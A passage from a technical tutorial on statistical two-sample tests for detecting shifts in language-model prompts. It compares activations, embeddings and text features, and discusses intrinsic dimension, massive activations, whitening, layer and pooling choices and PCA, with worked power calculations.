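For *n* = 1,000 and β = 2, ignoring constants, the rate is 0.22 if *s* = 10 and 0.37 if *s* = 20. If *s* = 4,096, it is 0.99, so a thousand points help very little. To detect a divergence half as large, a tester needs about 23 times as many points if *s* = 10 and 128 times as many if *s* = 20. Low intrinsic dimension helps a great deal, but 20 dimensions are still a lot for a method that relies on near neighbours.

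Cheng and Xie suspect that their noise bound is loose and conjecture that the full MMD test achieves a better rate of *n*^(−4β/(*s*+4β)), which would be about 0.05 for *s* = 10.

In one experiment, researchers made two samples by rotating an image of a handwritten 8 by random angles, drawn from a different distribution for each sample. Increasing the resolution from 100 to 1,600 pixels did not reduce the test's power at any bandwidth they tried. The best bandwidth was less than a third of the median heuristic's choice. A smaller bandwidth also separated two sets of about 6,000 ordinary digit images more clearly when 2.5% of one set came from an unusual group of 1s, though they ran this comparison only once.

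Bandwidth also matters to the theory. Cheng and Xie's result requires γ to shrink as *n* grows, but the median distance settles at a fixed value. *Regularization vs. Convolution in Kernel-Based Hypothesis Testing* (2026) notes that an MMD test with a fixed kernel does not achieve the best possible rate against shifts measured by this kind of divergence.

Distances can also concentrate when the intrinsic dimension is low. The curve (cos *t*, sin *t*, cos 2*t*, sin 2*t*, …, cos 2048*t*, sin 2048*t*) is one-dimensional but has the same variance in all 4,096 coordinates. The distance between two points is almost the same for every pair that isn't close together on the curve. A kernel with the median bandwidth is nearly linear on such data, and only a much smaller bandwidth can exploit the curve's one-dimensional structure.

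### The intrinsic dimension of activations

Most estimates of intrinsic dimension use distances between neighbours. The TwoNN estimator, for example, divides each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to the nearest. In *s* dimensions the median of this ratio is 2^(1/*s*), which is 1.07 for *s* = 10 and 1.0002 for *s* = 4,096.

Estimates of intrinsic dimension in language models are low. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a peak of about 19 to 22 in six small models with widths from 768 to 2,048. In *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026), Baroni, Cheng and colleagues also found values orders of magnitude below the width in six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The values were highest for 100-word texts and lower for sentences of 8 to 18 words, so estimates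 from short test sentences may be too low for long prompts.

The estimated dimension of activations also depends on the layer. In *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) gave multiple-choice questions to 28 open-weight models and found that the dimension typically rose through the early layers, peaked and then fell. This pattern was clearest in the outputs of each layer's feed-forward block and more gradual in the activation vectors that the layers update.

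Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, give good reasons not to take these estimates literally. A network's layers can stretch the data only by a limited factor, and such a map cannot increase intrinsic dimension, so the rise in the early layers can't be a rise in the true dimension. They argue that the true dimension of a language model's activations is zero, because there are only countably many possible texts and each one gives a single point. Using 10,000 texts and three models whose activations have 4,096 coordinates, they found that the estimates closely followed how evenly the variance was spread across directions.

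The dimension estimates also depend on the choice of texts. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, measured Qwen3-8B on texts that ended in a chosen word. Nouns appeared to have a higher dimension than prepositions, but the order reversed once both groups had 25 different words and 400 texts per word. When there are few distinct words, a point's neighbours all come from texts ending in the same word, so the estimate reflects how that word's representation varies with context, whereas with many distinct words it reflects variation across the vocabulary. Chat prompts often end with the same formatting token, so an estimate from ordinary text, which has many different last words, may not apply to a shift test on chat prompts.

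Still, these problems probably don't explain the whole gap between 20 and several thousand. The estimators are biased downwards in high dimensions, but a rough calculation suggests that TwoNN would return about 400 for 10,000 points from a Gaussian with 4,096 coordinates of equal variance. Activations clearly have much more local structure than such a Gaussian.

Real activations may not satisfy Cheng and Xie's assumptions. The theory allows noise around the surface only up to about γ/√*d* per coordinate, which for 4,096 coordinates is 1/64 of an already small bandwidth. A low estimate of intrinsic dimension does not show that the noise is within this limit. Osman and colleagues also found that, in early and middle layers, nearly all of a point's nearest neighbours came from text ending in the same word, which looks more like a collection of clusters than a single smooth surface. A smaller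 bandwidth helped with the digit images, which were also clustered, so the advice to try one seems sound even where the theorem does not strictly apply.

### Effective dimension and extreme coordinates

The other part of Yan and Zhang's assumption concerns dominant directions. The earlier noise formula for mean shifts, σ²√(8*d*)/*n* with *n* points per sample, assumed equal variances in every direction. For a general covariance matrix Σ, the noise becomes

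$$\frac{\sqrt{8\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)}}{n}$$

where tr(Σ²) is the sum of the squared variances along the principal directions. Squaring gives large variances a disproportionate weight. The effective dimension measures how evenly the variance is spread:

$$d_{\text{eff}}=\frac{(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma)^2}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)}$$

The effective dimension, *d*_eff, equals *d* if all directions have the same variance and 1 if a single direction has all of it. It also determines how strongly distances concentrate. For Gaussian data, the standard deviation of the squared distance is √(2/*d*_eff) times its mean, which is 2% for an effective dimension of 4,096 and 45% for 10. A tester can measure this spread on the reference sample. If squared distances vary by only a few percent, a median-bandwidth kernel is nearly linear on the data.

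Estimating the effective dimension directly requires a correction, because putting the ordinary sample covariance matrix into the formula gives a result that cannot meaningfully exceed the number of rows. With 500 rows from a distribution whose effective dimension is 4,096, the estimate is about 450. Yan and Zhang use an estimator of tr(Σ²) that corrects for this.

Language model activations often have a few coordinates with extreme values. Researchers call a coordinate an outlier or rogue dimension if it is unusually large across many tokens. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes massive activations as a handful of coordinates that, at a single token position, are hundreds or thousands of times larger than typical and barely change from one input to another.

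Suppose one coordinate has variance 10,000 and each of the other 4,095 has variance 1. Then tr(Σ²) is 10,000² + 4,095, and its square root is about 10,000. If all 4,096 coordinates had variance 1, the square root would be 64. The one large coordinate therefore makes the noise about 156 times larger and reduces the effective dimension from 4,096 to about 2.

A mean shift of one standard deviation in an ordinary coordinate is now very hard to detect. A calculation with the kernel itself shows that detecting it takes about 35,000 points per sample, compared with 459 before. The linear formula somewhat overstates the loss of power, because distances no longer concentrate and the Gaussian kernel levels off for points that are far apart.

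How often this happens depends on the model, the layer and the token. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found activation values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In models with such large values in the middle layers, one or two directions accounted for 50% to 90% of the variance in those layers, which implies an effective dimension of at most 8. In Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, the largest values were only 30 to 40, and it took hundreds of directions to account for the same share of the variance at every depth.

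A large constant value does not affect the test, because it cancels when you subtract one row from another. Massive activations barely vary across inputs and often occur at the first token, so a test on the last token of each prompt may avoid them entirely. But if a table mixes token positions, so that only some rows contain the massive value, that coordinate's variance is enormous, and a change in the proportion of rows containing the value can look like a shift in the prompts.

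Choosing an earlier layer can help, since *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces massive activations to one layer, from which they carry over to later ones. Newer architectures may not remove them. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), models of 160 and 290 million parameters were given a separate, protected channel for their answers, and the outliers reappeared inside it. Training choices also matter. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* cites a 1.4-billion-parameter model that avoided the usual outliers because it was trained with a different optimiser.

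### What standardising and whitening cost

The simplest remedy is to standardise the data by dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. In the example, all 4,096 variances become 1, the noise returns to its former level and the test again needs 459 points. The standard deviations should come from older data or from the two samples pooled. Using only the reference sample would treat the two samples differently and break the symmetry that the permutation test relies on.

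Standardising changes which shifts the test can detect. Suppose the mean of the extreme coordinate moves by half its standard deviation. In the raw data, this coordinate dominates every distance, so the test is close to comparing that coordinate alone, which would take about 63 points per sample. After standardising, the same shift is half a unit in one of 4,096 equally scaled coordinates, and the test needs 1,834 points per sample. Standardising is worthwhile if the extreme coordinate is a by-product of the model's internals, but harmful if it carries information about the prompts. Standardising also magnifies coordinates that hardly vary, including any that are mostly rounding error.

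Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation removes the dominant direction only when that direction lines up with a coordinate. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that rotate activations to spread outliers across many coordinates, so that the model can run at lower numerical precision. Rotation preserves every distance, so tr(Σ²) and the test's noise stay the same. But the dominant direction now runs across many coordinates, and the division no longer removes it.

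Whitening deals with this by rescaling the data along its principal directions, so that all variances are 1 and all correlations are 0. This requires estimating the full covariance matrix, which has about 8.4 million distinct entries for 4,096 coordinates. With fewer than 4,096 rows, the sample covariance matrix has no inverse, so whitening is impossible without an extra assumption. Slightly more than 4,096 rows are still too few for whitening to work well. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) note in *A Manifold Two-Sample Test Study* that Hotelling's test, the classical way to compare means after whitening, performs poorly when the dimension is a sizeable fraction of the sample size and is undefined when the dimension exceeds the sample size.

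Even if the covariance matrix were known perfectly, whitening would raise the effective dimension to its maximum of 4,096. It gives mostly noisy directions the same weight as the directions that contain most of the variation between prompts. If the activations do lie near a low-dimensional surface, whitening also inflates the noise around that surface, and Cheng and Xie's result requires that noise to be small. Whitening is safer after a projection to fewer dimensions, because there are far fewer covariances to estimate and the projection has already removed most of the noisy directions.

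## Activations, embeddings or text features: choosing what to measure

Instead of rescaling activations, a tester can run the test on embeddings or on text features such as length and topic. Like activations, these contain no more information than the text itself, but the choice of what to measure can change the number of prompts a test needs by a factor of ten or more.

### What activations can add to the text

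If a model's weights are fixed and its processing is deterministic, a prompt's activations are a function *f* of its text. Two batches of prompts from the same distribution then give activations from the same distribution, so activations cannot contain a shift that is absent from the text. The data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, puts this in terms of the KL divergence:

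$$\mathrm{KL}(f(P),f(Q))\le\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)$$

Embeddings and text features are functions of the text too, so the same limit applies to them.

Raw text contains the most evidence of a shift, but testing it directly can give the least power. Suppose a kernel gives two prompts a score of 1 if they are identical and 0 otherwise. This kernel is characteristic, so with enough data the test would detect any shift. But in a sample of a few hundred long prompts, probably no two are identical. Every shuffle of the sample labels then gives the same statistic, and the test detects nothing. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes this problem for model outputs. A representation that discards most of the text can give more power if it places prompts with similar content close together.

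In the earlier example, requests for medical advice rise from a tenth of prompts to a third. If the tester has an accurate topic label for each prompt, a standard two-sided comparison of proportions needs about 48 prompts per sample for a power of 0.8. But a test on these labels has no power to detect a change in how people ask about the same topics.

"The text" here means everything the model reads, including earlier turns, retrieved documents and the system prompt (the instructions an operator places before the user's message). If the tester computes text features from the user's message alone, activations can reveal a change that those features miss. Activations from the response also depend on the words the model sampled.

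The same prompt can also give slightly different activations on different hardware, or when the server processes it alongside different prompts. *DiFR* (2025), a method for checking that a provider runs a model correctly, has to allow for this numerical noise.

### New prompts or a new model

When the weights change, the same text gives different activations, so an alarm alone can't show whether the prompts or the model changed. Replaying the reference prompts through the new model separates the two causes:

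| Comparison | What differs | What an alarm means |
|---|---|---|
| Stored reference activations and today's activations | Possibly both | The prompts, the model or both changed |
| Reference prompts through the old model and through the new one | The model | The model changed |
| Reference prompts and today's prompts, both through the new model | The prompts | The prompts changed |

This works only if the tester has kept the reference prompts as text. Stored activations are not enough.

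The comparison between models runs the same prompts through both, so the tester can subtract each prompt's old activations from its new ones, which cancels the variation between prompts. If an update moves every activation vector by a tenth of a standard deviation in the same direction, an ordinary MMD test on 4,096 coordinates would need the 45,800 points per sample calculated earlier. With paired prompts, a single prompt is enough to detect the shift if the difference clearly exceeds the numerical noise. If the noise is large enough to matter, a permutation test should swap the labels within each pair rather than shuffle all the rows.

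*DiFR* shows how sensitive activations are to changes in the model. It used compressed activations as fingerprints and detected 4-bit quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, within about four tokens on Qwen3-30B-A3B. Detecting a subtler change, storing the model's cached computations for earlier tokens in 8 bits, took up to 16 to 20 tokens.

A detectable change may be harmless. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on the last-token activations of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations and personal information, and to tell unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. Duan then froze the probes and ran the same held-out prompts through up to twelve updated versions of each model.

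The score was the AUROC, which is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. Combining the models, probes, updates, six layers and five training subsamples gave 2,520 comparisons:

| Update | Median change in AUROC | Lost 0.05 or more | Fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (three families of methods) | −0.002 to −0.006 | 0.8% to 3.3% | 0% |
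| LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA, the same on a quantized model | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The effect also depended on which property the probe detected. Probes for personal information lost 0.05 or more in 57% of comparisons, compared with 8% for probes that separated unsafe requests from safe lookalikes. Retraining a probe on the new activations recovered most of the loss, so the information was still present, but in a different direction.

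The comparisons are not independent, because the five subsamples share most of their examples and the same few models and updates recur throughout. The percentages are therefore less certain than they would be with 2,520 independent comparisons. Still, the gap between quantization and fine-tuning is too large for this dependence to explain.

A probe can still work after quantization even if the activations have changed, because it uses only one direction, while a shift test usually uses all of them. The results in *DiFR* suggest that quantization does change the activations. Whether an ordinary test would detect the change depends on its size relative to the variation between prompts, which neither study measured. The safe policy is to recompute the reference activations after every update, including quantization.

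Duan also repaired the probes without new labels, by realigning the new activations with the old ones. In a targeted set of 216 comparisons, this fixed all 111 that needed repair. A tester could try something similar to keep using an old reference sample, but should fit the alignment on replayed prompts, because one fitted on live traffic could cancel out a real change in the prompts and make the test miss it.

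### Which layer

Before the first layer, the last token's vector depends only on which token it is and perhaps its position. Because chat prompts often end with the same formatting token, a test on that vector would have little or no power to detect a change in content. Later layers bring in information from the rest of the prompt. According to *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026), the prediction of the next token dominates in the final layers.

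Studies of probes disagree on the best intermediate depth, probably because the probes detect different things. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) chose layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B by cross-validation in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report an AUROC of 0.74 at 20% of the model's depth and 0.90 at 85% for detecting false statements made up by a model.

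These studies could use labels to choose a layer, which are usually unavailable in a shift test. A layer in the middle or somewhat later is a reasonable default. A tester who has examples of shifts that matter can compare layers on them and choose one before looking at the target window. Trying every layer on the target window and reporting the lowest p-value would raise the false-alarm rate.

Another option is to join several layers into one long vector. Hussain and Kantarcioglu gained 0.017 in AUROC by using four layers instead of the best single one. For an MMD test, the effect depends on how many of the layers shift. If the four layers had independent noise, detecting a shift in only one of them would need twice as many prompts as testing that layer alone, because the dimension is four times larger. Detecting a shift of the same length in all four would need half as many prompts as the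 single-layer test. The gain from a shared shift would be smaller in practice, because each layer updates the vector from the layer before, which makes real layers strongly correlated.

### Last token or average

The last token's vector is convenient, but it may be a poor summary of a long prompt. McKenzie and colleagues compared six ways of combining tokens in their probes and found that the last-token probe was consistently poor. The best three, which included a plain average, took every token into account. Their explanation is that whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of it. The other successful methods learned their weights from labelled examples, so the plain average is the easiest to carry over to a shift test. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) also used plain averages, for safety probes at 16 layers across four models.

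Averaging over tokens can dilute a change that affects only a few of them. If 20 tokens out of 2,000 change, the average moves by only 1% of the change in those tokens. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, from Google DeepMind, found that probes trained on short prompts did not generalise well to long ones. The paper describes a probe that uses the highest-scoring tokens, so that a small harmful passage in a long prompt would not be averaged away.

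Averages also depend on prompt length, even when the content is the same, because an average over fewer tokens is noisier. In an idealised case with equal-length prompts and independent token vectors, shortening every prompt by a fifth raises the variance of the average by a quarter. According to the earlier calculation, an MMD test on 4,096 coordinates can detect that increase with about 10 prompts per sample. The real effect is weaker because tokens from the same prompt share a topic and a style, but shorter prompts alone may still trigger an alarm.

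Massive activations make this worse. If one coordinate has a value of 8,000 at the first token and is close to zero elsewhere, its average is about 80 in a prompt of 100 tokens and 8 in a prompt of 1,000. The average then measures prompt length, and it may dominate every distance. Leaving out the first token avoids this if the massive values occur only there. Comparing prompt lengths separately also shows whether length alone could explain an alarm.

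Treating each token as a row, as Zakharov and colleagues do, avoids averaging altogether.

### Access, cost and privacy

| Representation | What the tester needs | Extra computation | After a model update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Access to the running model | Almost none | Recompute the reference sample |
| Embeddings | The text and a separate encoder | One pass through the encoder per prompt | No change if the encoder stays the same |
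| Text features | The text, or labels from a system that may read it | Negligible for length, a language-model call for some labels | No change if the labelling system stays the same |

Customers of a commercial model usually can't obtain its activations, so only the provider can run a test on them. Storing one vector per prompt takes little space. At two bytes per number, a vector of 4,096 numbers takes about 8 kilobytes, so a window of 1,500 prompts takes about 12 megabytes. Storing a vector for every token would take about 8 megabytes for a single prompt of 1,000 tokens.

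Activations should not count as anonymous. In the study by Duan, personal-information probes using only the last token had a median AUROC of 0.85 before any update, so activations indicate whether a prompt contains personal information. This doesn't show that someone could read the details, but it is reason enough to protect stored activations as carefully as text.

Text features can help when nobody is allowed to read the prompts. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes ProxyDrift, which Microsoft runs in a productivity suite with hundreds of millions of users. After each session, a language model inside the protected environment assigns labels such as intent, formality and output format, and the system adds simple measurements such as the word-count range. Each interaction gets values on 21 dimensions,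 and only these values leave the protected environment.

ProxyDrift compares production traffic with a set of test queries, one dimension at a time. It computes the Jensen–Shannon distance *d*, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no categories in common. It then converts this to an alignment score:

$$a=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{d}{\bar d}\right)$$

Here *d̄* is the average distance after randomly reassigning the test set's proportions to the categories. A weighted average combines the dimensions. Experts set the weights, and the formula reduces the weight of a dimension that largely duplicates others.

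The shuffling resembles a permutation test, but it moves proportions between categories instead of moving prompts between samples. The score therefore has no significance level and does not account for sample size. If medical prompts make up a tenth of one sample and a third of the other, and the only other category is non-medical, the score is about 0.36 whether the samples contain 30 prompts or 30 million. ProxyDrift would rate this score "average", its middle grade. The score measures the size of a difference, so a tester would need a separate test to know whether chance could explain it.

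The raw counts would support such a test. With only 21 dimensions, noise from irrelevant coordinates is a much smaller problem than with 4,096. But the test misses any change that the labels do not record. An update to the labelling model can also change the labels of identical prompts, so replay is useful here too.

### String kernels and embeddings on model outputs

The most careful comparisons of text representations in two-sample tests concern model outputs rather than user inputs. Gao and colleagues asked whether companies selling access to Meta's Llama models were serving the models Meta had released. A company might, for example, quantize a model to save money or add a watermark, a statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written.

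Their test sends the same prompts to the reference model and to the company's service, then compares the completions with an MMD test. The kernel compares two completions only if they answer the same prompt. They tried three ways of scoring a pair:

- **One-hot kernel.** The score is 1 if the completions are identical and 0 otherwise.
- **All-substrings kernel.** The score counts every sequence of tokens that the two completions share.
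- **Hamming kernel.** The score is the number of positions at which the completions have the same token.

The Hamming kernel is crude because it only counts the positions where two texts have the same token. If each word is a token, "The bank opened in 1972" and "The bank opened in London" score 4 out of 5. "In 1972 the bank opened" scores 0 against the first sentence, although the two mean the same thing. The kernel also isn't characteristic, so a test that uses it would miss some differences between distributions, however much data it had.

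The Hamming test did best in the main simulations, which used five models, 25 Wikipedia prompts, completions of up to 50 tokens and a significance level of 0.05. With an average of 10 completions per prompt from each source, it had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models. Its power also held up best as completions got longer. The median doesn't show that the test was much weaker at distinguishing a model run at 16-bit precision from the same model at 32-bit precision.

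Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services from the summer of 2024 and flagged 11. That result is now dated, but the comparison of kernels is still useful because it showed that a representation with a theoretical guarantee had less power at realistic sample sizes than one that missed some differences entirely.

Later work replaced strings with embeddings. *Prompt Detective* tests whether two sets of replies came from different system prompts. It averages the embeddings in each set and uses the cosine similarity of the two averages as its statistic. A test like this can miss a change that leaves the average embedding unchanged, such as replies becoming more varied. *Don't Change My View* (2025) adapts the method to look for ideological bias.

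Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, compare the distribution of similarities within one set of outputs with the distribution of similarities between that set and another. They avoid using full embeddings because estimating a distribution in hundreds of dimensions is impractical. This objection doesn't apply to an MMD test, which also reduces each pair of embeddings to one number and doesn't estimate the distribution. Their test registers only changes in meaning, as the encoder measures it, which they consider an advantage because they don't want rewording to trigger an alarm.

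Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, show how much this choice matters. They kept the weights of five small open models the same and changed only the system prompt, in three ways, which gave 15 cases. Four tests then checked whether the model was still the same:

| What the test measured | Cases in which it reported a different model |
|---|---|
| Text, with the Hamming kernel | 10 of 15 |
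| How highly the reference model ranked each token | 8 of 15 |
| Sentence embeddings of the replies | 3 of 15 |
| Which of several equivalent tools the model chose to use | 1 of 15 |

A system prompt consisting of a single space triggered the Hamming test for three of the five models. Wang and colleagues count these as false positives because the weights were the same, but the distribution of the text may have changed, in which case the test was correct. When nothing had changed, the test gave no false positives across 36 models. The auditor wanted to know about the weights, but the text also depends on the system prompt.

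The four tests used different sampling procedures, so we can't rank their power from these numbers. Fifteen cases are also too few to show whether embeddings or tool choices work better. The large gap between strings and tool choices is more convincing, particularly as the tool-choice test also detected a difference in all 630 pairs of distinct models.

The same issue affects tests on activations, because a new system prompt can change the activations for every user message. An operator should therefore recompute the reference sample after editing the system prompt, just as after updating the weights.

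### Prompt shifts measured from activations

Seegmiller and Preum used activations to measure how much real prompts had shifted in their 192 pairs of WildChat data. They averaged each prompt's final-layer activations over its tokens and compared samples of 1,000 prompts. They also computed measures from the text and from the model's token probabilities, and repeated everything on 72 pairs of random samples from the same collection:

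| Measure | Computed from | Random pairs | Time | User group | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAUVE | Activations | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Δ-score | Activations | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| BLEU | Shared word sequences | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.019 |

MAUVE groups the activation vectors into clusters and compares how often each sample falls into each cluster. The Δ-score measures how typical one sample's prompts are of the other sample. For the first three measures, a lower number means a larger shift. Perplexity measures how poorly a model fine-tuned on the old prompts predicts the new ones, so a higher number means a larger shift.

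MAUVE separated the real shifts from the random pairs most clearly. Its value for random pairs had a standard deviation of 0.01, and the average shift between user groups was more than 20 standard deviations from the random pairs. With BLEU, the same shift was about one standard deviation away. Perplexity was slightly lower for user groups than for random pairs, so access to the model does not guarantee a sensitive measure.

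This is encouraging evidence for using activations, but MAUVE and BLEU differ in method as well as representation. MAUVE compares clusters, while BLEU counts overlapping phrases. MAUVE might have worked just as well on ordinary sentence embeddings.

Seegmiller and Preum also did not run a test with a set significance level and measured power. They could have used the random pairs to set a threshold and then counted how many of the 192 real shifts exceeded it. But random pairs drawn from the whole collection may understate the variation between ordinary batches. High-volume users often sent the same template repeatedly, so a few people could make one batch look unusual.

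A simple text feature might have detected some of these shifts. Seegmiller and Preum read a small selection of prompts chosen to show the differences and found that the later ones tended to be longer and to contain more formatting instructions.

### What trained classifiers suggest

Researchers have compared activations with text much more often in classifiers than in two-sample tests. The results are mixed.

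McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on synthetic conversations and tested them on six other datasets. The probes performed about as well as text monitors built from language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, using roughly a millionth of the compute. With false alarms limited to 1% of harmless conversations, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best text monitor caught 55%. Combining a probe with a text monitor often beat either alone, which suggests that they make different mistakes. The probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* matched text classifiers built on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro at detecting cyberattack requests, using less than a ten-thousandth of the compute.

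Some of the apparent success of activation-based detectors comes from clues in the text. Hussain and Kantarcioglu examined six benchmarks for detecting made-up answers. In four, the prompt contained both the correct answer and the false one. On one of these, a simple comparison of the words in the two answers reached an AUROC of 0.98 without access to the model. On a benchmark without this flaw, the word comparison was no better than chance, while probes on activations reached 0.91. On another, none of the 22 methods did clearly better than chance.

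The 0.91 means that a linear probe could find the signal in activations where a word comparison could not. The activations came from the prompt and the response, so a powerful enough method could in principle recover the same signal from that text. In a similar control, Chia and Pan (2025), in *Probing Latent Subspaces in LLM for AI Security*, were 69.4% accurate at predicting whether an attack on a model would succeed when they used activations, and 56.4% accurate when they used sentence embeddings.

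Activations may also lose their advantage when the model or benchmark changes. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, predicted whether a model had judged a program correctly. On Qwen3-Coder-30B, a probe on selected directions in the activations beat the model's own stated probability by 0.09 in AUROC, even in programming languages absent from its training data. On gpt-oss-20b, no method stood out, and the predictors did not transfer reliably between benchmarks on either model.

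Classifier accuracy and two-sample power measure different things. Accuracy describes how well a classifier handles single inputs after training on labels, which identify the direction that separates the classes. A shift test compares whole batches, usually without labels.

Suppose a probe on 4,096 coordinates has an AUROC of 0.91 for some property, and the share of prompts with that property rises from 10% to 20%. If the data are Gaussian with equal variances within each group, the mean probe score moves by 0.19 within-group standard deviations. An MMD test on all the coordinates needs about 12,800 prompts per sample for a power of 0.8, while a test on the probe's scores needs about 500. Both tests start from the same activations, but the probe's accuracy is a poor guide to the power of the MMD test.

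A classifier that is right only 56% of the time is nearly useless for judging one prompt, but it can still support a powerful test. If one batch contains only one kind of prompt and the other batch only the other kind, comparing the average scores of about 140 prompts from each gives a power of 0.8, under the same assumptions.

### A direct comparison

No published study appears to test activations, embeddings and text features on the same prompt shifts, with the same sample size and significance level. Liu, Guo and Dong's study of model extraction compared five sentence encoders, and *AgentProv* compared strings with embeddings, but neither included activations. Seegmiller and Preum did not measure power.

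The experiment would not be hard to run. WildChat can supply the prompts, and any open-weight model can supply the activations. The tester would take one prompt per user, to keep the rows independent, and then create several kinds of shift:

- a change of month or location, as in the study by Seegmiller and Preum
- a change of topic that affects 5%, 10%, 25% or all of the target window
- a change of length with the topics held fixed
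- a rewording that keeps the meaning, such as a more formal style

Each representation would go through the same MMD permutation test at the 0.05 level, with 100, 300 and 1,000 prompts per sample. Using the same prompt samples for every representation would make the comparison more precise. About 1,000 runs without a shift would estimate the false-alarm rate to within 1.4 percentage points, and 500 runs per shift would estimate a power of 0.8 to within about 3.5 points.

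For the result to be meaningful, the tester would have to choose the layer, pooling and encoder on one set of shifts and report results on another. Otherwise activations would have an unfair advantage, because they offer so many layers to choose from. The experiment should also include a version in which every representation has the same number of dimensions. Without it, if a 384-dimensional embedding beat a 4,096-dimensional activation vector, the reason might be its smaller size rather than what it encodes.

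### Which representation for which question

Without that experiment, the best guide is what the tester wants an alarm to mean:

| Monitoring question | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Have users started asking about different things? | Embeddings from an encoder that stays the same, or topic labels |
| Have prompts changed in length, language or format? | Text features |
| Are prompts still like those used to train a probe? | Activations, at the probe's layer and with its pooling |
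| Has an update changed a model whose activations are available? | Activations on replayed prompts, compared pair by pair |
| Has the model behind a commercial service changed? | Its outputs on fixed prompts, as strings or tool choices |
| Has traffic changed when nobody may read it? | Labels assigned inside the protected environment |

Activations are the natural choice for the third question because the probe takes them as input. A change in the activations can affect the probe even if the topics look the same, though many changes will be in directions that don't affect its output. For general monitoring of prompts, activations have no proven advantage over embeddings, and they need a new reference sample after every model update. A provider who already has them may still prefer them, since using them adds almost no expense and they reflect everything in the model's context.

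## Reducing dimension before testing

A tester who chooses activations still has thousands of columns. One remedy is to reduce these *d* columns to a much smaller number *k* before testing, for example by projecting each row onto 32 directions. This removes noise but can also remove the shift, so power may go up or down.

### How much a projection gains or loses

For a mean shift δ, the signal is ‖δ‖² and the noise is proportional to the square root of tr(Σ²). Suppose a projection keeps a share *f* of the squared shift, and the projected data have covariance matrix Σ_k. The projection then multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by

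$$f\,\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_k^2)}}$$

If every direction has the same variance, the square root equals √(*d*/*k*). There are two cases worth working out for *d* = 4,096 and *k* = 32:

- **The projection keeps the whole shift.** Here *f* = 1, and the ratio rises by a factor of √(*d*/*k*), which is about 11.
- **The projection is random.** It keeps *k*/*d* of the squared shift on average, or 0.8%. The ratio is multiplied by √(*k*/*d*), so it falls by a factor of about 11.

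For a shift of one standard deviation, the full test needs 459 points per sample to reach a power of 0.8. The first projection cuts this to 48, and the second raises it to about 6,100. A projection from *d* to *k* dimensions breaks even when it keeps a fraction *f* = √(*k*/*d*) of the squared shift, so a projection to 32 dimensions helps if it keeps more than 9%. This threshold is easy to meet for someone who knows roughly where shifts tend to occur.

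Reducing dimension can help much more with detecting changes in covariance. By Yan and Zhang's approximation, the ratio for a covariance change of fixed size rises by a factor of up to (*d*/*k*)^(3/2), or about 1,450, if the kept directions contain the whole change. The approximation is loose at 32 dimensions, but the gain should still be large.

### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the data vary most, and the tester keeps the first *k*. PCA ranks directions by variance alone, so the ones kept may not be those in which a shift occurs.

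Suppose 32 directions of the activations have a variance of 100 and the other 4,064 have a variance of 1. The mean then moves by one standard deviation along a single direction. The table gives the points per sample needed for a power of 0.8:

| Direction of the shift | All 4,096 directions | First 32 components | Other 4,064 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| High variance | 48 | 48 | No sample is large enough |
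| Low variance | about 4,000 | No sample is large enough | about 460 |

PCA does not increase power in the first row because it keeps nearly all the noise in the full test along with the whole shift. The 32 leading directions it keeps account for only 44% of the total variance but 99% of tr(Σ²), which determines that noise. In the second row, PCA discards the shift, so its power stays at the false-alarm rate of 0.05.

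PCA does better when the variances are more even. If the 32 large variances were 4 instead of 100, PCA could triple the signal-to-noise ratio of a shift in the leading directions. So PCA suits shifts along the directions in which prompts vary most, such as a change in the balance of common topics. A topic that is rare in the reference data contributes little variance, so the direction that separates it from other topics may not be among the leading components.

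The tester should fit the components on older data or on both samples pooled without their labels, for the same reason as when standardising coordinates. Pooling makes PCA slightly more likely to keep the direction of the shift, because a mean shift δ adds ‖δ‖²/4 to the pooled variance along that direction when the samples are the same size. In the example, this raises the variance from 1 to 1.25, which is far too small to place the direction among the first 32 components.

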